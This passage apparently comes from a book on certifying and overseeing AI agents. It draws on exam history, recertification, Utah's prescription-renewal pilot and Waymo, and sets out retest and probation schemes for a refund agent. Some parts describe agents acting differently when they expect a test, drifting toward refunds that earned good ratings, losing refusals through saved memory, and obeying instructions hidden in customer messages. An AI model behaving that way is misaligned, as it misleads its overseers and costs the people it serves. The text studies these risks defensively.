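Another weakness of testing at scale is that a test covers only the situations somebody thought to include. Anthropic, for example, had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Fear of punishment does not share this weakness, because an official who meets an unfamiliar kind of bribe already knows that accepting it could end their career. But incentives also fail, as they did when some Qing examiners took bribes even though the penalty was death.

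The reply is fairly convincing for refunds, because the payments are small and go through a payment system whose records the agent can't edit. The argument from missing incentives is much stronger for an agent that administers the computers that store its logs.

The shop can also measure whether the agent behaves differently when the agent expects a test. It can put copies of settled requests into the ordinary queue, intercept the payments, and give the agent the same requests in a run labelled as an examination. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 4% of 1,000 unlabelled requests but only 2% of the labelled ones. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred comparisons, so the shop should base the permission on the 4%. If the agent does worse on the labelled requests, the shop should still use the unlabelled result, and it should keep phrases such as "test account"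 out of its live order system.

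## When the duties or the agent change after certification

The shop tested its refund agent on one set of requests, under one refund policy, with one model. Any of these can change while the certificate stays the same. Drift is a change in the duties, the surroundings or the agent that makes an earlier test result weaker evidence.

An agent's duties can change after certification. A doctor who qualified in 1990 now prescribes medicines that did not exist then, and a refund agent has to apply a new rule when the shop cuts its return period from thirty days to fourteen. The conditions can also change while the duties stay the same. A driver who passed the test in a quiet town may move to a large city, and fraudsters may start sending the refund agent AI-generated photographs of broken goods. The certificate holder can change too. A surgeon's eyesight may get worse, or the agent's supplier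 may replace the model.

Repeating the original examination helps only when the agent has changed. If its duties have changed, for example because of a new refund policy, a perfect score on the old questions may mean that the agent still applies the old policy.

### How long a good mark lasts

In 1990 Charles Hulin, Rebecca Henry and Sonya Noon reviewed the research on predictive validity and concluded that it usually falls over time. Critics replied that much of the evidence came from laboratory tasks and college grades. In a 1988 study of military jobs, Frank Schmidt and colleagues had found that people with higher ability scores kept their advantage for at least five years.

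A 2018 study by Jeffrey Dahlke and colleagues helps explain the decline where it occurs. The researchers compared test scores from up to four consecutive years of high school with grades from four years of college. The scores predicted grades less well in later years of college than in earlier ones, but for any one year of college, older scores predicted grades nearly as well as recent ones. Most of the decline therefore came from changes in what determined good grades, not from the age of the scores.

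Without use, specific skills fade faster than general ability. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that after more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

In the United States, the standard aviation rules require airline captains to return to a simulator every six months for a check or approved training, and to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Nobody knows how many accidents the checks prevent, because no comparable airline goes without them. But what the checks cover matters. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies in a simulator. The pilots responded well when an emergency came in the form they had practised, but more slowly and less consistently when it came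 as a surprise.

Regulators can also misjudge which changes need a new test. Pilots qualified on the previous Boeing 737 could move to the 737 MAX after a short computer course, which did not cover new software that could push the nose down. Two crashes killed 346 people. In 2020 the American regulator required simulator training before the aircraft could return to service.

### The dispute over recertifying doctors

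The American Board of Internal Medicine issued lifetime certificates until 1990, when it switched to certificates that expire after ten years. Researchers could then compare doctors who had qualified at nearly the same time under different rules. In 2014 Bradley Gray and colleagues, several of them from the board, found no difference between the two groups in the growth of avoidable hospital admissions among patients, but costs grew about 2.5% less for patients of the doctors who had to recertify. The same year, John Hayes and colleagues compared 105 doctors at four veterans' hospitals on ten measures of care and found no significant differences between the two groups.

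Evidence in favour of recertification comes mostly from doctors who chose to renew. In a 2018 study by Gray's team, patients of doctors who had renewed were a few percentage points more likely to get recommended tests, such as blood sugar checks for diabetics. But conscientious doctors may be more likely both to renew and to order the tests.

Recertification is meant to address a real problem. Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues reviewed 62 studies in 2005, and just over half found that doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure the study used. Some of these doctors had probably forgotten things, while others had never learned about newer treatments. Still, studies of recertification give only weak support for a long examination every ten years. One 2015 estimate put the cost at about $23,600 per internist per decade, mostly in lost time. Since 2022 the internal medicine board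 has offered the alternative of answering 30 questions a quarter, which can follow changes in medicine much more closely.

### The late Qing syllabus

The Qing examinations had never matched a magistrate's work closely, and in the nineteenth century they matched what the state needed from its officials even less. After the Opium War of 1839–42, officials had to negotiate treaties, run arsenals and deal with foreign banks. From the 1860s the government opened schools for languages and engineering, but the classical degree remained the better route to office. In 1887 the government introduced a special quota for mathematics, and one candidate passed under it the following year. The military examinations still tested candidates on drawing heavy bows and lifting stones in 1901.

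The Guangxu Emperor abolished the eight-legged essay in 1898, and the Empress Dowager Cixi restored it within months. After foreign armies occupied Beijing in 1900, the court replaced the eight-legged essay with essays on Chinese government and foreign institutions. In 1905 it abolished the examinations altogether, at the urging of senior officials including Yuan Shikai and Zhang Zhidong.

Historians disagree about how much the examinations were to blame for China's weakness. The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1995 that they had drawn talented people away from science for centuries. Elman sees them as a largely successful way of producing an elite with a shared culture, and thinks reformers blamed them for failures that had other causes. Ying Bai's 2019 study partly supports Lin. After the examinations were abolished, prefectures that had held larger degree quotas gained more modern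 firms and sent more students to Japan. But Bai and Ruixue Jia had found in 2016 that such prefectures also produced more revolutionaries, so abolition had a political drawback. The syllabus probably did waste talent, but a better one would not have given the dynasty enough tax revenue or ended the quarrels at court.

Reform was slow partly because millions of men had spent years preparing for the old examinations. Certifiers of AI agents may meet similar but milder resistance, because suppliers who have already passed must pay to retake an examination each time it changes.

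### What can change behind an agent's name

A clerk who returns from holiday is recognisably the same clerk, but an agent's supplier can change nearly everything about it except its name and login. Shajari lists what can change: the model, instructions, tools, settings, saved memory, learned skills and the other agents it works with. If the refund agent asks another company's agent to check for fraud, an update at that company can make the refund agent's decisions worse.

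Suppliers can also change a model without changing its public name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests from August and October 2025 in which a simulated user described delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. In August, ChatGPT-5's harmful behaviour, such as encouraging the delusion, outweighed its helpful behaviour about ten to one. In October, under the same name, the balance was roughly reversed. The tests used only 14 opening prompts, and different researchers ran each one. But GPT-4o scored about the same both times, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the whole change.

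An apparent reversal is not always good evidence of an update. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect was strong in eight runs of one dated GPT-4o version in May 2026 and exactly zero in eight runs in June. It concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model silently, but a fault in the test software could also produce eight exact zeros.

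Newer versions are not always better. In *DelusionEval* (2026), the rate of behaviour linked to delusions rose from 32.3% in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% in GPT-5.4. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of Claude models, found that some newer versions broke formatting rules that other software relied on. With such a change, a refund agent could decide correctly and still fail because the payment system can't read its answer.

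Even a change of settings can alter how a certified agent behaves. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's answers to questions about its conduct looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan tested only two small models and caused the drift deliberately. But if an agent is examined with reasoning on, a business that later switches reasoning off to save money may be relying on behaviour the examination didn't measure.

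An agent's memory can change its behavior without any action by the supplier. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a service agent that learns from its records that refunds bring good ratings, and starts offering refunds nobody asked for. They gave models invented histories of this kind in 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time did what had earned good feedback, at the expense of the user or the business. In a separate test, a coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it saved lessons from ordinary programming work. Both tests used models that developers have since replaced.

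Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* that everyday conversations could lead newer models to save notes that weakened their habit of asking for confirmation. They scored the notes rather than the agents' later actions, so the size of the effect on behaviour is unclear.

### Harness updates and ordinary variation

Harnesses change even faster than models. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five popular programming harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. They tested 35 releases of one harness, Qwen Code, with the same model and the same 50 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend, while token use rose by over 70% between the earliest and latest releases. Every harmful change the researchers traced had passed the project's automated checks.

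Some of that 16-point range is luck. The researchers ran each task twice per release, and the two runs disagreed 12.3% of the time. With that much variation, 35 identical releases would typically show a range of about 10 points.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs. On hard programming tasks, changing the harness altered 13% of outcomes at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. But some combinations showed real differences. One harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one of them by 14 points with a different model.

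Other studies are similarly divided. *OfficePrism* (2026) found a median gap of 8.6 points between the best and worst of five harnesses on office tasks, although noise alone would produce some gap. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) found that most models' scores varied by no more than 2.3 points across harnesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the harness's strategy moved one model's score by 27 points on retail customer-service tasks, but it used just 15 tasks, and chance differences were about half that size. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that the agreement between rankings of models in different harnesses ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on the benchmark. A harness update is therefore often harmless, but one that was harmless for someone using a different model may still affect the shop's agent.

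### Permissions that depend on current evidence

Shajari's scheme also specifies what should happen to an agent's authority when something changes:

1. The control system checks whether each piece of evidence is valid, meaning authentic and in date, and whether it applies to the current state of the agent and its surroundings. It uses only evidence that passes both checks.
2. The usable evidence supports claims, such as "this agent can trade safely on its own".
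3. The principal's policy turns the supported claims into current authority, always within the principal's ceiling.
4. Whenever that authority changes, its version number goes up. Each approved action carries the number under which it was approved, and the system rejects actions with an old number.

The most useful part is the distinction between whether a test result is valid and whether it still applies. A refund agent's result from January may be genuine and still provide little evidence of how the agent will handle a new kind of fraud in June.

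In Shajari's main test, a trading agent had a ceiling of $30,000 an order, and the policy let it place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. The simulated market then entered conditions that the agent's earlier tests had not covered. The agent and its test results were unchanged, but the results no longer applied. The system cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, so the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. When the market returned to familiar conditions, the agent got its authority back.

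Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy still allowed live orders of up to $5,000. In another test, an order had been approved under the old authority, and the system blocked it before it reached the simulated broker. When Shajari changed the colour theme of a dashboard, the agent's authority stayed the same.

The scheme rests on its author's own controlled tests in one domain, and it needs someone to list which evidence depends on which conditions. It ignored the dashboard because no evidence depended on it, but it would also ignore an important condition that someone had forgotten to list. It also can't respond to a change that nobody detects, such as a silent model update.

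### Which changes need a retest

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its model changes until it passes a new validation, with no exceptions for agents in the top two tiers. Suspension makes sense for an agent that can do serious harm, but the shop can instead go back to having an employee approve refunds during the retest. It can also match the retest to the change.

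| Change | Example | Retest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing that affects decisions | New colours on the staff dashboard | None |
| A different mix of familiar requests | Fraud rises from 10% to 20% of requests | None, but recalculate the results |
| Instructions, tools or harness | A new parcel-tracking tool | Partial, on a sample from every duty |
| A rule within an existing duty | A shorter return period | Partial, with new requests for that duty |
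| Model, reasoning setting or type of memory | The supplier replaces the model | Full |
| A new duty | The agent starts approving exchanges | Full for that duty, partial for the rest |

The shop can recalculate the agent's overall score if it kept separate results for each duty. In the earlier example, the agent caught only 60% of fraudulent requests, so its overall score falls from 95.1% to 91.2% when fraud doubles, although the agent is no worse. The agent's saved memory is harder to handle because it can change daily. The shop can avoid constant retesting by restoring the memory to its certified state every night.

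For a partial retest, *RADE* (2026) recommends a fixed set of old requests plus a set of new ones, and a simple measure:

*D* = share of requests on which the old and new versions reach different outcomes

The outcome for a refund should include the amount, or *D* will not reflect a change from $40 to $80. The shop also needs to know how often two runs of the old version produce different outcomes, a comparison Kaplan calls a null test. Suppose two runs of the old version differ on 18 of 600 requests, while the new version differs from the old on 42. Chance would not easily explain the increase, so an employee should read the 42 cases. At the 44 cents per task used earlier and $1.50 per check, running both versions on the 600 requests and reading the changed cases costs about $590.

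*RADE* compares each version with the one before it, which can miss gradual drift. Ten updates that each change 1% of decisions may all look harmless but together change nearly 10%. The shop should compare each new version with the version it certified.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no measure that reliably predicted across models and tasks which requests a model would handle worse after an update. Retesting a random sample from each duty is therefore safer than retesting only the requests that seem most at risk, though it costs more. A random sample of 600 requests still has only a 45% chance of including one affected by a fault that occurs in one request in a thousand.

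To detect unannounced updates, the shop can rerun 100 old requests every week for $44. If the agent normally changes its decision on about three of them, ten or more changes would happen by chance only about once in a thousand weeks, so that many should trigger a larger retest.

A full retest is much more expensive. Running the refund agent's 2,700-request examination costs about $1,200, and having an employee mark 2,700 new requests adds about $4,050. If the supplier replaces the model every six weeks, full retests cost roughly $45,000 a year. A shop whose agent pays 1,000 refunds a week without approval saves $78,000 a year in checking, before counting the agent's mistakes, so retesting uses up more than half the saving. A shop with 200 such refunds a week saves only $15,600, which is less than the retests cost.

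The smaller shop may also receive too few requests in six weeks to build a new examination. It could reuse old requests if the supplier has agreed not to store them, which would cut the annual cost to about $10,000. Or it could keep the certified version as long as the supplier offers it and test only every third or fourth replacement. The shop would then get improvements later, including fixes for tricks that fraudsters already know.

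## Probation, supervised work and withdrawal of permission

Even a full retest covers only the requests its writers included, and the agent's mistakes in it cost nobody any money. Examinations for people have the same limits, so most states and professions require a period of supervised work between the examination and full authority. A probationer is also much easier to dismiss than a confirmed official.

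### Probation for officials and judges

Probation in the Indian Civil Service began with more study. From 1859 to 1864, according to Robertson, recruits trained for a further year in Calcutta, Bombay or Madras, depending on where they would serve. From 1865 to 1871, they effectively had to qualify in two Indian languages. After 1871, one language was enough, though extra languages helped with promotion.

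Officers then gained power over other people in stages. The Code of Criminal Procedure of 1872 let a third-class magistrate imprison an offender for up to one month, a second-class magistrate for six months and a first-class magistrate for two years. A new assistant usually started in the lowest class and rose after passing departmental examinations in law and language. If he wrongly imprisoned someone early in his career, the sentence would therefore usually be a month at most.

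Brazilian judges who ranked higher in the entrance examination tend to decide more cases. Judges there serve two years before they get tenure, after which they can lose their posts only for a crime or an administrative offence. Dahis and colleagues report that the National Justice Council punished just 82 judges between 2005 and 2017, 53 of them with compulsory retirement on pay. Brazil has roughly 18,000 judges, so the council punished about one in 3,000 each year, although local courts also discipline their own judges. Tenure is meant to protect judges who rule against the government, but it also makes the first two years nearly the only time when a court can easily correct a bad appointment.

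Some people also behave better during probation than after it. In 2005 Andrea Ichino and Regina Riphahn studied 858 employees of an Italian bank who had three months' probation before they gained protection from dismissal. Their absences rose significantly once they were protected.

### Residents and new drivers

Medical graduates in the United States must pass licensing examinations, but they also spend three to seven years as residents, treating patients under supervision. Many programmes now grant independence one task at a time. In a scheme developed by the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate, a trainee first watches a procedure, then does it with a supervisor in the room, then with a supervisor within reach, then alone, and finally supervises others.

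The quality of this training matters even among doctors with similar marks. In 2009 David Asch and colleagues compared complications in 4.9 million births in Florida and New York. Patients of obstetricians from the worst fifth of residency programmes had complications in 13.6% of births, compared with 10.3% for the best fifth. Adjusting for the doctors' licensing scores hardly changed the gap. Training may not explain the whole gap, because better programmes may attract doctors who are better in ways that marks don't capture.

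Graduated driver licensing applies the same idea to teenagers, who first drive with an adult, then alone with limits on night driving and passengers, and then without special limits. A 2011 review by Kelly Russell and colleagues found that in the programmes' first year, crashes among 16-year-olds fell by a median of 15.5% and injury crashes by 21%. These figures are per head of population, so part of the gain came from teenagers driving less.

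Strict licensing programmes may have only delayed some of the risk. In 2011, Scott Masten and colleagues linked the strictest American programmes to 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds. They found no clear change for ages 16 to 19 together. The increase among 18-year-olds may have occurred because some had less practice and others waited until 18 to avoid the restrictions.

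New drivers crash most often in their first month alone. A 2003 Canadian study by Daniel Mayhew and colleagues found that their crash rate fell by about 40% over the first seven months. Learners with an adult beside them crash much less, partly because the adult keeps mistakes from becoming crashes. The shop should likewise expect the agent's record to look better with supervision than without it, and check the agent's work most closely just after removing the approval step.

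### What supervised work adds

The shop's old refund requests already contain a realistic mix of cases. Supervised work also exposes the agent to things those files can't contain, such as customers who argue with its answer, this month's frauds, and faults in the live payment system.

Suppose that 2% of live requests are of kinds the test doesn't include, and that the agent gets half of them wrong. These requests add a percentage point to its error rate, and no amount of testing on the kinds already included would reveal this. In 1,000 supervised requests, the shop would see about 20 of the new kinds, with mistakes on about ten.

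The shop can also estimate how much it still hasn't seen, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

share of future cases that are of unseen kinds ≈ *N*₁ ÷ *n*

The fraction *N*₁/*n* estimates the share of future cases that will be of new kinds, where *n* is the number of cases so far and *N*₁ is the number of kinds that have come up exactly once. If an employee sorts 1,000 requests into kinds and 12 kinds appear once, about 1.2% of future requests will probably be of new kinds. The estimate depends on how finely the employee sorts, and it assumes that customers don't change. But it gives the shop a better reason to end or extend probation than a fixed date does.

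### What probation costs and misses

If a supervisor approves an agent's work by habit, the record of approvals is not evidence that the work was good. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

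The shop can measure how many mistakes employees catch by planting some among the agent's proposals. If employees catch 60% of the planted mistakes and reject 2% of the agent's real proposals, the agent's true error rate is probably about 3.3% (2 ÷ 0.6), assuming the rejections are correct and the real mistakes are no harder to spot than the planted ones. An employee can also decide each request before seeing the agent's answer, which takes longer but prevents the agent from influencing the decision.

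Even attentive supervisors can't catch a serious fault that doesn't occur during probation. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 refunds has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a probation of 1,000 refunds. Hard limits on what the agent can pay protect against such faults better than a slightly longer probation does.

Probation also exposes real people to the agent's mistakes. Some do little harm, such as a refund that arrives a day late, but a patient who gets the wrong medicine may not recover. Where harm is hard to reverse, the agent should spend longer at a stage where it can't act on its own.

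### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has put a medical AI agent on probation. The agent, made by Doctronic, went live in January 2026. It asks patients about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health, checks a pharmacy record, and recommends whether to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law don't technically allow an AI program to do this work, but that Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

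The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, required doctors to review every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the agent could send renewals itself, and doctors would review all of them afterwards. From then on, doctors would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

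With 192 medicines on the list, 250 patients would have meant an average of little more than one patient per medicine. The state has since tightened the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agent can now act alone on a group of medicines only after 250 prescriptions from that group have been filled and the office has given its approval, so prescriptions for blood pressure pills no longer count towards antidepressants.

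Even after 250 reviews without a serious mistake, the serious error rate could be as high as 1.2%. If the 1,000 later reviews were also clean, that limit would fall to 0.24%, so the second phase matters more than the first. The agreement provides for a review of every case in that phase, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases, which would produce much weaker evidence.

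After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Over the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor instead asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

The 97% figure is biased in the agent's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has started an independent evaluation. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agree with the agent as often as with each other. That is encouraging, but two doctors may disagree over harmless details while the agent makes a different, more dangerous kind of mistake.

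The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a recent pregnancy, the doctor might not know about it either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a pharmacy record may leave out, including blood tests, new kidney disease and notes from a recent hospital stay. The office recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their full records or have a free video appointment.

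The memorandum mainly argues that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests with limited review, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based on the pharmacy record alone. The memorandum concedes that this is not a complete defence, since a pharmacist may know the patient, and missing information matters most in long-term illness.

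The agent has mostly erred towards caution. Doctors considered escalation unnecessary in 31% of the cases that it passed to a doctor on clinical grounds. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. If it does, the earlier reviews will be of a stricter agent than the one in use, and some of them should not count towards the 250.

The safety record is reassuring but short. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents and rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. However, outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

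The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for immediate suspension in April. It objected that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment and that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a doctor was still approving every renewal. Their reason addresses the worry about immediate harm, but not the board's objection to letting the agent act alone later.

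Other critics want tighter limits. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. The health law scholar Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that most of the medicines are low risk, but she warns that permissions tend to spread beyond their original scope. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in *JAMA Health Forum*, is more favourable and calls the safeguards meaningful.

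The critics have already improved the pilot. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular medicines, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the pilot's list and adding checks for blood thinners and steroids. Flecainide has since come off the list. Experts found this problem by reading the list, which was quicker and safer than waiting for a supervised case to go wrong.

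### Waymo's record and the freeway closure

Waymo's driverless cars have a far longer record than any agent in an office. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Although Waymo did this analysis itself, a difference this large over so many miles is strong evidence that the cars are safer on average where they drive.

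There is less evidence on deaths because they are much rarer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the American average, and Waymo has only just driven that far.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, according to Carscoops, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix.

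A system can have an excellent average record and still have a serious fault. Suppose that one in every 100,000 miles driven by self-driving cars runs through an unusual road closure, and that a car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. This raises the total number of crashes by only 0.1%, far too little to notice in a comparison with human drivers, but road crews at those closures face much more danger than the average suggests. Because the cars share their software, several can make the same mistake on the same night.

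California's response fits the evidence fairly well. It withdrew the permission that the incident put in doubt and let the cars keep driving on city streets, where most of their record comes from. A shop whose agent mishandles a product recall could similarly require approval for recall refunds while letting the agent continue with the rest.

### A staged grant for the refund agent

Some of Utah's newer pilots specify in advance how an agent gains and loses permission. One lets an agent from Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to later review only after the doctors and the agent agree in at least 95% of cases and the agent misses no "hard stops", which are conditions that require it to hand over to a person. A severe adverse event returns the agent to full review. Doctronic's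 agent would fall below 95% on the first doctor's judgment but pass after the second opinion, so a standard has to specify how to count disagreements.

The shop could set up five stages for refunds of up to $100. It handles about 200 such refunds a week, averaging $50 each. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence to move up | What moves it down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
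| Observe only | Records a decision that the employee doesn't see | At most 3 wrong in 600 | Already the lowest stage |
| Propose | Recommends a decision; the employee makes the payment | At most 1 wrong in 300, and employees catch 45 of 50 planted mistakes | 5 wrong proposals in 300 |
| Act with approval | Makes the payment once the employee approves | 300 payments with no wrong account or double payment | Any wrong account or double payment |
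| Act within limits | Pays up to $500 a day alone; an employee checks every payment the next day | At most 3 wrong in 600 | A fourth wrong payment |
| Act and be audited | Pays up to $2,000 a day alone; an employee checks 50 random payments a week | Already the highest stage | 3 wrong in a week's sample |

The shop can afford three wrong decisions in 600 on $100 refunds. The weekly audit costs $75. If the agent's true error rate is 0.5%, a weekly sample of 50 will contain at least three mistakes only about once in nine years. If the rate rises to 5%, each audit has a 46% chance of finding at least three, so the shop will probably notice within two weeks.

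Some events, such as obeying an instruction hidden in a customer's message or altering its own records, should return the agent to observing regardless of its average. If the records are merely missing, the shop should require approval until it recovers them, because it can't tell how the agent is doing without them.

At 200 refunds a week, the whole sequence takes about fifteen weeks, more than half of them at the $500 limit. If the supplier replaced the model every six weeks and each new version had to restart from the first stage, the agent would never finish probation. The shop could instead let a new version that passes its retest start at the approval stage.

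These rules give the supplier a reason to hide bad news. Utah requires companies to treat escalation as a sign that the tool is working correctly, and says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. The shop needs similar terms, and its own employees should choose and mark the audit sample.

### Withdrawing permission

The shop can withdraw the agent's permission in seconds, without a hearing, by changing a setting in the harness. The agent has no pension to lose or family to support. Utah can likewise end a pilot at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right in taking part. In Brazil, by contrast, even serious misconduct by a judge usually leads to a long procedure and may end in paid retirement.

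A principal that can easily withdraw permission can grant it on less evidence, provided that mistakes are small and noticed quickly. If a bad agent would cost a shop $500 a day and an employee would notice within two days, the shop risks about $1,000 by trying it. By contrast, a court that appoints a bad judge may have to keep that judge for thirty years. The advantage of easy withdrawal disappears when the first mistake is irreversible, such as permanently deleting a database or causing a patient's death.

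Withdrawal also gets harder as people come to depend on the agent. If the shop has dismissed the employees who used to handle refunds, turning the agent off leaves 200 requests a week with nobody to decide them. Patients who rely on an AI agent for their renewals need a doctor if a pilot ends. The principal should keep enough trained staff to take over and have them practise, perhaps by switching the agent off one day a month.

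A benefits agency under pressure to save money might withdraw an agent because it correctly grants claims that officials would like to refuse. Tenure protects judges from this pressure, but nothing protects an agent or the claimants who benefit from its decisions. The agency should be able to suspend the agent immediately, but it should publish its reasons and the test results before replacing the agent with one that refuses more claims.

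## Who examines agents, and what a result opens or closes

A benefits agency that wants to refuse more claims can write the examination so that only strict agents pass, instead of withdrawing a generous agent. Nineteenth-century reformers had a similar worry about ministers and party bosses, who had their own reasons for wanting particular candidates to pass, so they had separate commissions run the examinations.

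### Why commissions took over examining

Before 1855, British departments that tested recruits set their own tests, and a minister who had promised someone a post could make sure the test was easy. The Civil Service Commission then took over the testing, but patrons still chose who could sit, and an honest examiner can do little to prevent a rigged contest when someone else chooses the candidates. According to a story that reformers liked to repeat, William Hayter, who managed patronage at the Treasury, kept a pair of hopeless candidates to compete against whichever man he wanted to appoint.

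The Pendleton Act of 1883 set up a three-member commission in the United States, with no more than two members from the same party. The commission sent the hiring office the names of the top exam scorers, at first the top four, and the office chose among them. Managers kept some choice but couldn't appoint a friend who had failed, except to exempt posts, and customs managers moved much of their hiring to those posts. Examining was never fully separate from hiring, because the local examining boards consisted of federal employees, often from the office with the vacancy.

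A candidate's sponsor makes a poor examiner too. The East India Company's directors nominated the students at Haileybury and also governed the college. Thomas Malthus, who taught there, complained in 1817 that the directors' interest in their nominees made it hard to expel the unruly ones. An AI supplier that tests its own agent has the same conflict of interest.

An outside examiner still has a conflict of interest if the candidate pays. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, when the true figure was about 59%. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 plants, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report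 a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the source of the fee mattered by itself.

The shop is a fairly good examiner of its own refund agent, since it loses money when the agent is wrong. The manager who bought the agent may still want it to pass, so someone from another team should mark the test. The benefits agency needs an outside examiner more than the shop does because claimants bear most of the harm from its mistakes. A certifier that serves many customers could copy Gujarat by having suppliers pay into a common fund that assigns the examiners.

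### Proposed certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues propose certificates based on their five levels of autonomy. For the refund agent, the levels might look like this:

| Level | User's role | What the refund agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the employee asks, for example by finding an order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the employee, who can take over at any time |
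| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, but asks for information and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, but stops when it is stuck or a payment needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | Decides everything; the employee can read the logs or switch it off |

An autonomy certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent operates at a particular level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would check the argument with private tests. A new tool or environment would require renewal, though a minor change could get a quicker review.

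These certificates cap how independently an agent behaves and do not show that it is competent. An agent that recommends paying every refund request could hold a level 4 certificate as long as it reliably stops for approval. The certificate still helps a shop that connects its agent to another company's, because the shop can find out in advance whether the other agent will act without asking.

The test that Feng and colleagues suggest doesn't fit the purpose of checking a cap well. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first works alone. A user then gives it more help in each round until it reaches a set success rate, and the help it needed determines its level. An agent that never asks anyone anything and is often wrong would need a lot of help to reach that rate, so the test could give it a low level even though it acts with complete independence. A certifier should instead count how often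 the agent acts without a required approval.

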